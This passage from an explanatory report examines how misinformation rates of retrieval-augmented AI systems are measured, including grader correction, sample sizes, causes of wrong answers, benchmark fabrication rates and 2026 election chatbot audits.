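where n is the number of replies that the model grades, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and other replies in the calibration set. When M is 2%, the factor M² makes the uncertainty about sensitivity almost irrelevant, while the uncertainty about specificity keeps nearly its full weight. Suppose the model grades 10,000 replies and people grade 100 wrong answers and 100 others. The 95% margin of error is then about 3.8 percentage points, which is useless for a rate of 2%. With 1,000 others instead of 100, it falls to about 1.3 points.

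People could instead grade 1,100 randomly chosen replies without the model grader. This would take the same number of human labels and give a margin of about 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected model grader is more precise than this. In the example, the true rate would have to be above about 4.4%, even if the model could grade an unlimited number of replies. The correction is therefore least useful for the systems with the lowest rates, where the uncorrected figure is also most misleading.

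The model can still save work by choosing which replies people should read. In the example, people could check all 47 flagged replies and a random 300 of the other 953. They would confirm 18 wrong answers among the flagged replies. If they found none in the random sample, there could still be about nine among the 953, so between 1.8% and 2.7% of the 1,000 replies would be wrong. This takes 347 human judgements instead of 1,000. In a similar design, Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which their graders disagreed and 233 of the remaining 831. They gave the second group more weight to make up for the answers left out.

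Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human grades and uses the model only to adjust the estimate. The estimate is h + λ(p − pₕ), where h is the share of replies that people grade as wrong in a sample, pₕ is the share of that sample that the model flags, p is the share of all replies that it flags, and λ is a weight that depends on how well the model grades. Suppose people find 2.0% wrong in a sample of 500, and the model flags 5.2% of that sample but only 4.7% of all replies, so the sample was probably a little worse than average. With the best weight for this grader, about 0.38, the estimate falls to 1.8%. The margin of error would be nearly a fifth smaller than with the human grades alone, provided that the model has graded far more replies than people have.

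Both methods can fail if the evaluator uses one calibration set for several systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on MMLU-Pro biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw grades from another model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers: its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the shared calibration set and the system being graded.

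Even a good grader may be more accurate on some RAG systems than on others. For example, a system that often hedges or abstains is harder to grade than one that answers in a few words. Fiedler recommends calibrating the grader separately on each system where possible. A report should also state whether its figures are corrected and give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with their uncertainty, for each system.

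### How many questions a test needs

Even with perfect grading, a sample of questions gives only an estimate of the rate. If the true rate is M, the chance of seeing no wrong answers in n independent questions is (1 − M)ⁿ, which is about 5% for M = 1% and n = 300. Finding no wrong answers in 300 questions is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit after finding no wrong answers is about 3/n. The table gives this limit for several test sizes, along with the 95% confidence interval when 2% of the answers are wrong.

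| Questions | Upper limit if none are wrong | Interval if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% to 2.6% |

The same limits apply to each group that the evaluator reports separately. A system that abstained correctly on all 54 of LIT-RAGBench's questions without evidence could still answer about 5% of other such questions when it should abstain.

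These figures assume that the questions are independent. If ten of the 20 wrong answers come from one outdated page, the test contains less information than it would with independent questions, and the true interval is wider. The bootstrap can account for this. It draws many new samples from the results, with replacement, and records how much the rate varies between them. The evaluator should draw whole groups of related questions, such as all those about the same page, and keep repeated runs of a question together. The peer-review study resampled whole papers to keep related pairs together.

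Comparing two systems takes more questions than measuring one. Suppose their true rates are 2% and 3%, and each answers a separate random sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions per system is about

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/0.01² ≈ 3,800.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 2.5% would take almost four times as many questions.

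Asking both systems the same questions usually reduces this number. Some questions are hard for every system, and those that both get wrong don't help show which is better. Suppose both systems err on 1.5% of the questions, the first alone on another 0.5% and the second alone on another 1.5%. Their rates are still 2% and 3%, but the only questions that add noise to the comparison are the 2% that exactly one system gets wrong, so about 1,600 questions are enough. The evaluator must pair the two systems' results by question when estimating the uncertainty, as Fiedler also advises, or the benefit of using the same questions is lost. If the systems' errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, the test still needs about 3,800 questions, although the evaluator has to write only one set of reference answers.

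## Why do models give wrong answers when they have documents to work from?

To lower a system's misinformation rate, a developer has to know what causes the wrong answers. If the handbook system replies "12 weeks" when the handbook grants 16, the search may have missed the page on parental leave, or the model may have misread or ignored it. Better search would help find a missed page, but it wouldn't stop the model from misreading a page or correct one that is outdated.

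### Routes to a wrong answer

Leung and colleagues sorted the errors of their RAG pipeline into 16 types, grouped by the stage that caused them. Many of their examples come from a test set about company reports, court judgments and hospital records.

The search may miss the passage that contains the answer. One question was about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group and Energex, but the top-ranked passages were all about one of them. The reply presented Vanguard's $200 million purchase of a studio as financing, when the company had raised $100 million. Sometimes the error comes from how the software split the documents. A passage linking typhoons to the Pacific Ocean referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so a search about typhoons in the Philippines ranked it too low. The reranker can also discard a passage that the search has found. When asked which of two defendants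 had the longer sentence, the system chose the one with four years because the reranker had dropped the passage showing that the other had received eight.

The model may have the right passage and misread it, or combine facts that don't belong together. In one reply, it added two figures from the documents and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million instead of $30 million. In another, it treated December 2021 as earlier than October 2021.

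A model can answer from a passage that covers a similar subject but doesn't contain the answer. In one case, the documents did not name the stock exchange on which a company called Retail Emporium traded, but several highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

The source itself may be false or, like the old handbook, outdated. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the corpus from their classification, so their counts do not show how common such sources are.

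A model may answer from memory instead of the retrieved source, for example by replying "12 weeks" when the page gives 16. It may also use memory to fill a gap in the documents. When one system was asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give, it worked out a figure of $85 million from general knowledge of accounting.

### Which stage is most often at fault

An automatic classifier labelled 832 errors that the pipeline made on 3,108 English questions. Three types accounted for about three-quarters of them: passages that the search missed (229), passages that lost their meaning when the software split the text (207) and passages that the model misinterpreted (178). Only 34 errors were invented content, which many people call hallucination. Only four came from the model relying on memory, probably because it had learned little about these companies and court cases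 in training.

The classifier's labels are rough. The researchers labelled 377 of the errors themselves, and the classifier assigned the same stage to only 58% of them. It attributed errors to the generator more often than the researchers did. By the researchers' labels, three-quarters of the errors began before the generator received anything. The 832 errors also include incomplete answers and unnecessary abstentions, so they do not measure the misinformation rate.

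The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the generator. Total errors fell from 832 to 534 because the model received the right passage more often. Errors that the classifier traced to the earlier stages fell from 560 to 246, but those it traced to the generator rose slightly, from 272 to 288, so the model was no better at using the passages it received.

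### The rate as a sum over types of context

Whatever happens in the earlier stages, the generator receives one of three types of context. The passages contain the right answer, contain no answer, or support a wrong one. The overall misinformation rate M is the sum, over these types, of the share of questions with that type of context (s) times the misinformation rate within it (e):

M = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃.

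Suppose a model answers 3% of questions wrongly when the context is sufficient, 20% when the answer is missing and 60% when the context is misleading. The table shows its results for two invented employers, one with a well-kept handbook and one with a neglected handbook.

| Context | Wrong answers within type | Share of questions, well-kept | Wrong per 100 questions, well-kept | Share of questions, neglected | Wrong per 100 questions, neglected |
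|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 3% | 80% | 2.4 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Missing | 20% | 15% | 3.0 | 25% | 5.0 |
| Misleading | 60% | 5% | 3.0 | 15% | 9.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 8.4 | 100% | 15.8 |

The same model has a misinformation rate of 8.4% for one employer and 15.8% for the other. A vendor's figure from a clean test corpus is therefore of little use for predicting the rate for a customer whose files are in poor order.

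By the same calculation, correcting old pages would help the second employer more than buying a better model. A model that made only a third as many errors with sufficient context would lower the employer's rate from 15.8% to 14.6%. Correcting enough old pages to move 10% of questions from misleading to sufficient context would instead lower it to 10.1%.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to decide what counts as sufficient context. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan, wrote an explanatory article, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), which gives the example of a question about the laboratory whose room 404 gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room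 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one about broken links and mistyped addresses is relevant but insufficient.

A sufficient passage in this sense can be false. The CERN story, for example, is a myth according to Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the Web there. The researchers deliberately allow false passages so that a system can check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer. But their definition groups the outdated handbook page with the current one, while the table above lists the outdated page as misleading.

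A language model can do much of the work of estimating the shares. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether the context was sufficient on 93% of 115 test cases. It labeled the context sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the supporting web pages, but for only about 45% in MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Someone who knows the facts still has to separate the true passages from the misleading ones.

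### How missing context turns abstentions into wrong answers

A model should usually abstain if the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, but Joren and colleagues found that adding passages made models less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro (released in May 2024) abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. The share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o (the August 2024 version).

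Abstaining less often is fine when models answer correctly instead, as they did in many cases. The results for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model from June 2024, are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. Part of this increase may reflect harder questions, since the second figure covers only those for which retrieval had failed. The researchers suggest that any added context makes a model more confident, even when the context does not help.

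Retrieval does not always have this effect. Mistral 7B, another small model, abstained less often on MuSiQue questions when it had documents (11.8%, down from 29.8%), but its wrong answers also fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. It already guessed so often without documents that retrieval had little room to increase its wrong answers.

Joren and colleagues also tested models on the 115 difficult cases whose context people had labelled. The last column is the average for the two types of context, weighted by their shares of 54.8% and 45.2%.

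| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 29.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the four models when it had sufficient context, but it gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4o when it didn't. At these rates, Claude would misinform users less often than GPT-4o only if the search found sufficient context for more than about 69% of questions. Each rate comes from only 52 or 63 questions, so the 69% is rough, and all four models are now old.

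A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many right answers. On three larger question sets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model had learned the answer in training or could supply a fact that the passages lacked. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers given, the share that were right rose by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone, though Gemma did not improve on one question set.

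Another remedy is to search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that checks whether it has sufficient context before it answers. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the checking step triggers another search for terms such as "rashes". The product answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it had to choose among four collections of documents. The article reports only accuracy, so the product's misinformation rate is unknown.

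### Why an instruction to abstain fails with misleading context

A check for missing information does not protect against a page that contains the wrong information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, published in August, measured the difference with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It uses 1,000 questions from two public sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gives a model five passages for each question in one of four conditions:

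- **Supportive:** all five passages come from the sources that support the answer.
- **Degraded:** three supporting passages appear with two that are on a similar subject but do not contain the answer.
- **Missing:** none of the five contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

Software made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer with another of the same kind. In a passage about the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. This produced usable passages for 532 of the questions. Because the questions stay the same across conditions, any change in how often a model answers must come from the passages.

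Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The table shows the share of questions they answered, averaged over the models and question sets. In the last two columns, the right response is always to abstain.

| Procedure | Supportive | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 91.7% | 6% | 58.2% |
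| Told to abstain if the passages are not enough | 79.3% | under 1% | 41.6% |
| Told to reason about this first | 78.5% | under 1% | 37.8% |
| Conflict check | 33.4% | under 1% | 13.3% |
| Passage check | 54.7% | under 1% | 14.0% |

When the answer was missing, the models almost always abstained as instructed. When given a misleading passage, they still answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right, so the misinformation rate in this condition was about 40%. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. They were instructed to check whether the passages contained enough information, and a false passage meets that condition.

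The conflict check uses the model's memory as a second source. The model answers once with the passages and once without them. If the two answers differ and the model is at least 50% confident in its answer from memory, the system abstains. This cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the answers the models had got right with supportive passages.

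If misleading context is rare, the check discards many right answers to prevent a few wrong ones. With the well-kept handbook, where 5% of questions have misleading context, it would prevent about 1.4 wrong answers caused by that context per 100 questions, but it would also discard half of the right answers drawn from good pages.

The passage check uses a separate model to compare each passage with the answer from memory, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts that answer. This check withheld 31% of the right answers, compared with half for the other check, and gave nearly the same protection. Both checks fail if the model's memory contains the same error as the passage. They also do almost nothing if the model can answer too few questions from memory. Phi-4-mini gave no answer from memory to 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the conflict check reduced the share of misleading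 questions it answered only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

This makes the checks a poor fit for private documents. A model that has never seen an employer's policy cannot use its memory to catch an outdated page. If it recalls the federal figure of 12 weeks with high confidence, the conflict check would block a correct answer of 16. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to diagnose the problem and does not recommend them for use.

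The planted errors misled the models much more often on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, than on HotpotQA, where they need several. When told to abstain if necessary, Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions and 27.9% of those from HotpotQA. A false name may break the links between facts in a HotpotQA question, which would make the error easier to notice. Real errors in a handbook are often single facts, such as an outdated number of weeks, and nothing else on the page would look wrong.

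### Tests of larger models

*RAG-Stress*, published in October 2026, covers 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. These two are no longer their makers' best models, but they are far stronger than those in GRAB-RAG. The researchers changed one fact in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. Their misleading rate is how often a model gives that wrong answer to questions it got right without documents.

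The rate includes only questions that the model had already answered correctly, which separates the effect of the passage from ignorance. A model that would have got a question wrong anyway may be no less accurate after reading the passage, even if it gives the planted answer. But when a model switches from a right answer to the planted one, the passage is the likely cause. As a check, the researchers gave two small models the unedited passages, and the models almost never produced the planted answers.

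The models worked under two instructions, one to treat the documents as the primary source even if they appeared mistaken, and one to prefer their own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives the misleading rate for five of the systems on general trivia and on English-language medical exam questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the passage.

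| System | Trivia, documents first | Trivia, own knowledge first | Medicine, documents first | Medicine, own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% | 21% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 26% | 42% | 24% |
| Search-R1 | 50% | 41% | 53% | 44% |

The stronger models resisted false passages better, but they still abandoned a correct answer about one time in five when told to put the documents first. When they were allowed to use their own knowledge, they did this less than half as often. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, followed the false passage more than 40% of the time under either instruction. The other three search-trained models also followed it often, though the comparison cannot show whether their training was the cause.

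The misleading rate can exaggerate the difference between a strong model and a weak one because it covers only the questions each model answered correctly without documents. Of the 1,000 medical questions, that was 912 for GPT-5.6 and 583 for Llama 3 8B. Under the documents-first instruction, GPT-5.6 switched from a right answer to the planted one on about 195 questions (21%), and Llama did so on about 243 (42%). Llama may also have adopted planted answers to many of the other 417 questions, but the rate excludes those.

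Telling models to prefer their own knowledge barely reduced accuracy when the passages were true. For the seven commercial systems, average accuracy on trivia with unedited passages was almost the same under both instructions. On the medical questions, it was about two points lower with the own-knowledge instruction. Both sets of questions cover public facts that strong models mostly know. The same instruction is riskier for a system that answers from an employee handbook, because the model may give the federal 12 weeks of parental leave instead of the employer's own policy.

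Human reviewers checked 1,000 of the edits, and 88% met all four criteria, including that the passage read fluently and did not reveal the right answer. Keeping only those edits slightly widened the gap between the two instructions. Across all 15 systems, the average misleading rate on trivia with the documents-first instruction was 37% when the false statement came at the end of the passage and 30% when it came in the middle.

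A model has less basis for rejecting a false passage if its training did not cover the subject. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, asked models about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so their training could not supply the answers. In one task, the only relevant document came from an unreliable source, such as a fan fiction site. The prompt included instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and abstain if unsure. OpenAI's o3 used the unreliable document at least 99% of the time for every kind of source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its rate ranged from 37% for posts labelled as coming from the forum 4chan to 71% for fan fiction.

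Results were much better when a reliable source contradicted the unreliable one. In one pair of documents, an encyclopedia gave an agency's budget as $11 billion and a short story gave it as $9.5 billion. In 11 of 12 pairings of sources, o3 failed to give the reliable source's figure 1% to 8% of the time. In the other pairing, it failed 28% of the time. The models could also rank the sources correctly by reliability when asked, but they rarely acted on this knowledge when they had only an unreliable source.

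A smaller experiment by Yigit-Sert, on common misconceptions, also found that true passages offered some protection. GPT-4o abandoned 57% of its 74 right answers when all three passages were false and 42% when only one was. But it also abandoned 38% when none had been falsified, perhaps because the automatic search had returned incomplete or irrelevant text. Most of the losses with one false passage therefore came from something other than that passage.

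These results suggest that the error rate for misleading context depends heavily on whether the model has other information to check the false passage against. For a handbook, that would usually be the current page, retrieved alongside the old one. The model would then have to recognise which page was current, even though both came from the same trustworthy source. Ahdritz and Kleiman did not test this, but they expect outdated information to be harder for models to discard than information from a plainly unreliable source.

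## What rates have been measured in current models and products?

In tests from 2026, the rate of wrong answers ranged from about 1% to almost 80%. The rate depends heavily on the model, the questions, and how the evaluators define an error. Some of these tests give the model the documents. Others question chatbots that search the web, so their results also include errors caused by the search.

### Tests that supply the documents

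*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with fictional facts, and software turned them into documents and questions. Most evaluators start with documents and write questions about them. Roig's database holds the right answer to every question, so a program can grade the replies without a human or model grader.

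The method, called RIKER, has no search step. Each model receives the whole document collection with the question, so the results concern only the generator. Some questions can be answered from a single document, and others require the model to combine facts from several. A third group cannot be answered from the collection, either because their subject appears nowhere in it or because the relevant document leaves out the detail. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions for which the model invents an answer.

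The table shows eight of the models, each with about 32,000 tokens of documents. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Model | Accuracy on single-document questions | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.3% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |
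| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47.4% | 79.5% |

These figures come from the settings at which each model was most accurate. Even at the settings that minimised fabrication, only seven of the 35 models had a rate below 10%, and the median was about 25%. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.2%.

A model that is good at finding facts may still invent answers. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally accurate on single-document questions, but Llama invented answers nine times as often when the documents didn't contain one. If 10% of staff questions had no answer in the handbook, these invented answers alone would give Llama a misinformation rate of about 5%, compared with 0.6% for GLM 4.5 Air.

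The full misinformation rate would also include wrong answers to answerable questions. For those questions, Roig reports only accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from needless abstentions. The missing breakdown makes little difference to GLM 4.5's rate. The model failed on 2.3% of single-document questions and 1.9% of unanswerable ones, so its misinformation rate on any mix of the two is at most 2.3%. For Llama, which failed on 10% of single-document questions, the rate in the handbook example could be from 5% to 14%.

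Most models invented answers more often when given more text. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of the unanswerable questions with 32,000 tokens of documents, 14% with 128,000 and about 70% with 200,000. All 11 models that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to at least 10%. A RAG system that gives the model a few short passages is closer to the 32,000-token test, while one that loads whole files into the prompt may be closer to the 200,000-token test.

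The same method can also give very different rates for the same model. In Roig's earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens. Two months later its rate was 7.0%. Roig had added many more questions by then, which may explain some of the change. The software that runs a model can also affect the rate. DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers 6.4% of the time on one make of server and 14.4% on another, and Roig suspects the two were running different versions of the same program. An organisation that runs its own model should therefore measure the rate on its own installation.

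RIKER doesn't cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but *confabulations*, an older benchmark by Lech Mazur on GitHub, does. People checked that the supplied texts don't answer any of its 201 questions. The benchmark reports both how often each model invents an answer and how often it fails to respond, so a model can't do well simply by refusing.

Mazur found that Llama models tended to be cautious, inventing less but failing to respond more often. Roig found nearly the opposite, with fabrication rates of 27% to 53% for the three largest Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models. The two tests used different questions, documents and prompts, and some different model versions. A model that is cautious on one set of unanswerable questions may not be cautious on another. Mazur's repository was last active in August 2025, so its results don't show how 2026 models behave.

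### Rates of unsupported statements

Some of the best-known "hallucination rates" measure faithfulness to a document. The software company Vectara has published a leaderboard of such rates since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the original version uses a detection model called HHEM to look for hallucinations. Each language model summarises a document, and HHEM checks the summary against that document.

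In this test, models summarize a document rather than answer a question, and it doesn't matter whether the document is true. The test would count no errors in a faithful summary of the outdated handbook, but it would count a true fact added from the model's training as an error. A low rate on the leaderboard is evidence that a model stays close to its source, which is useful in a RAG system, but it doesn't measure the share of users who get a false answer.

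Vectara has since added a second leaderboard, which also covers question answering and turning data into text. Its grader, FaithJudge, is a language model given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. Vectara developed it because existing detectors had limitations. Mazur had complained of the same problem, reporting that a popular leaderboard based on summaries and a model grader had a very high error rate and ranked models differently.

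Google's FACTS suite also includes a test of faithfulness to supplied documents. Scores ranged from 62% to 74%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, but the remaining answers were not necessarily false. Another part of the suite, like AA-Omniscience, tests recall without documents. On that part, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 45% of the questions.

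Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results and found that the cited sources did not support about 11% of factual claims. Most of these unsupported claims were not invented. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which describes the researchers' paper, reports that only a small fraction were fabricated and the rest lacked citations.

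### Answers to voters' questions

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of chatbots. The most detailed came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers in June from six models with web search available. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about matters such as registration and postal voting, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish.

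The researchers compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model then flagged possible mistakes in each reply, and seven analysts assigned the final labels. In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Refusals were a separate category, but these three figures add up to 99%, so few or no replies were refusals. The 12% is therefore close to both the misinformation rate and the error rate among attempted answers.

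The report's headline figure, that 29% of the English replies were flawed, includes incomplete replies. The researchers called a reply incomplete if its core was correct but it left out a required step, which could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Some of these replies should count as misinformation. The misinformation rate was between 12% and 29%, depending on how many of the incomplete replies left voters with a false belief.

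OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English replies accurate and complete, so its misinformation rate was at most 11%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave outdated information in 20% of its English replies, so it misinformed users at least about 1.8 times as often as GPT-5.5.

Many errors came from rules that had recently changed, as with the old handbook. A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania can't reject an otherwise valid postal ballot only because the voter misdated the envelope or left it undated. All six models gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages. In Arizona, voters whose signature doesn't match the record now have five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days.

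Models did better when the question asked about a rule directly. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. Of 12 replies to questions about this requirement, 10 mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. A test of narrow questions with short answers would probably miss this kind of error.

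Searching seems to have helped, since only about a third of the replies that cited no source were complete, and the researchers think most of those replies were written without a search. Otherwise, neither the number nor the type of sources was clearly related to accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's.

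Replies were worse in Spanish, where 55% were accurate and complete and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The share of accurate and complete replies was 16 percentage points lower, mostly because more replies left out information, and the share of outdated or inaccurate replies was six points higher.

In English replies to the leading questions, the models refuted the false claim 91% of the time and affirmed it in only 4 of 300 replies, or about 1%. Most of the other replies took no clear position. These models often gave the wrong deadline for fixing a signature but almost never endorsed a claim of election fraud. Few people write about a change to a deadline in Arizona, but De la Fuente and colleagues point out that journalists and fact-checkers have covered the well-known fraud claims extensively, which gives models plenty to draw on.

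These rates are probably not typical of the whole country. The researchers chose states with recent changes, lawsuits or controversies, where outdated answers are most likely. They also tested five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. They asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

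Other election audits in 2026 produced figures from 0% to 90%, largely because they counted different things. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting on the study, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline or election date. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

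The company Forum AI used a much broader measure. It put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and concluded that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) also reports that nearly 36% of those answers contained at least one factual error. That figure is closer to a misinformation rate, although it counts a minor wrong detail the same as a wrong polling place.

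At the other extreme, States United's *AI and Elections* found an error rate of 0% in some sets of responses, though these still had gaps. The platforms directed voters to their state's election website less than half of the time, and the organisation considers this referral the most important test of whether an answer is useful. A voter who got an answer with no false statements might not know where to find the missing information.

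### Repeating the same questions for ten weeks

A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next, either because the model's output varies or because its search returns something new. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact designed its benchmark to detect such changes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers labelled the replies by hand for factual accuracy, sourcing, timeliness, consistency and balance.

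The pattern resembles the one in the American study. No chatbot repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the sensitive subjects, and many answers were reliable. The recurring faults were harder to notice. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. If someone in Scotland asks about an entitlement, a correct statement of the English rule is misinformation unless the answer makes clear that the rule applies only to England.

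Each chatbot answers the same questions every day, giving about 70 answers per question, which is enough to see whether an error is constant or occasional. But there are only 22 questions, so a single question that a chatbot always gets wrong adds 4.5 percentage points to its error rate.

The benchmark's reassuring result on falsehoods also depends on which falsehoods the testers chose. In a separate analysis that August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models replied with misinformation. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles correcting the claims, which a search could have found.

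### How refusals and false answers changed over time

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of replies that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained access to the live internet, according to NewsGuard, as quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

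NewsGuard's three outcomes are a false claim, an accurate reply and no answer, so the share of accurate replies follows from the other two.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Gave an accurate reply | 51% | 65% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 26% | 35% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points and the misinformation rate rose by 17 points in the same year. Under the scoring rule described earlier, the 2025 chatbots were better only if a wrong answer does less than about 80% as much harm as a right answer does good. Few people would accept that assumption for false claims about the news.

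NewsGuard considers the disappearance of refusals a key factor in the increase, and the totals fit that explanation, but it can't account for all of the increase. The news site The Decoder reports that Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% of them a year later. Because Perplexity had no refusals in 2024, its later errors replaced correct answers.

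In August 2025, the rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's model, with Gemini at 17%. All the published rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot was given 30 prompts. If so, Claude gave three false answers, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 2% to 27%. The test can distinguish Claude's rate from Inflection's but not from Gemini's.

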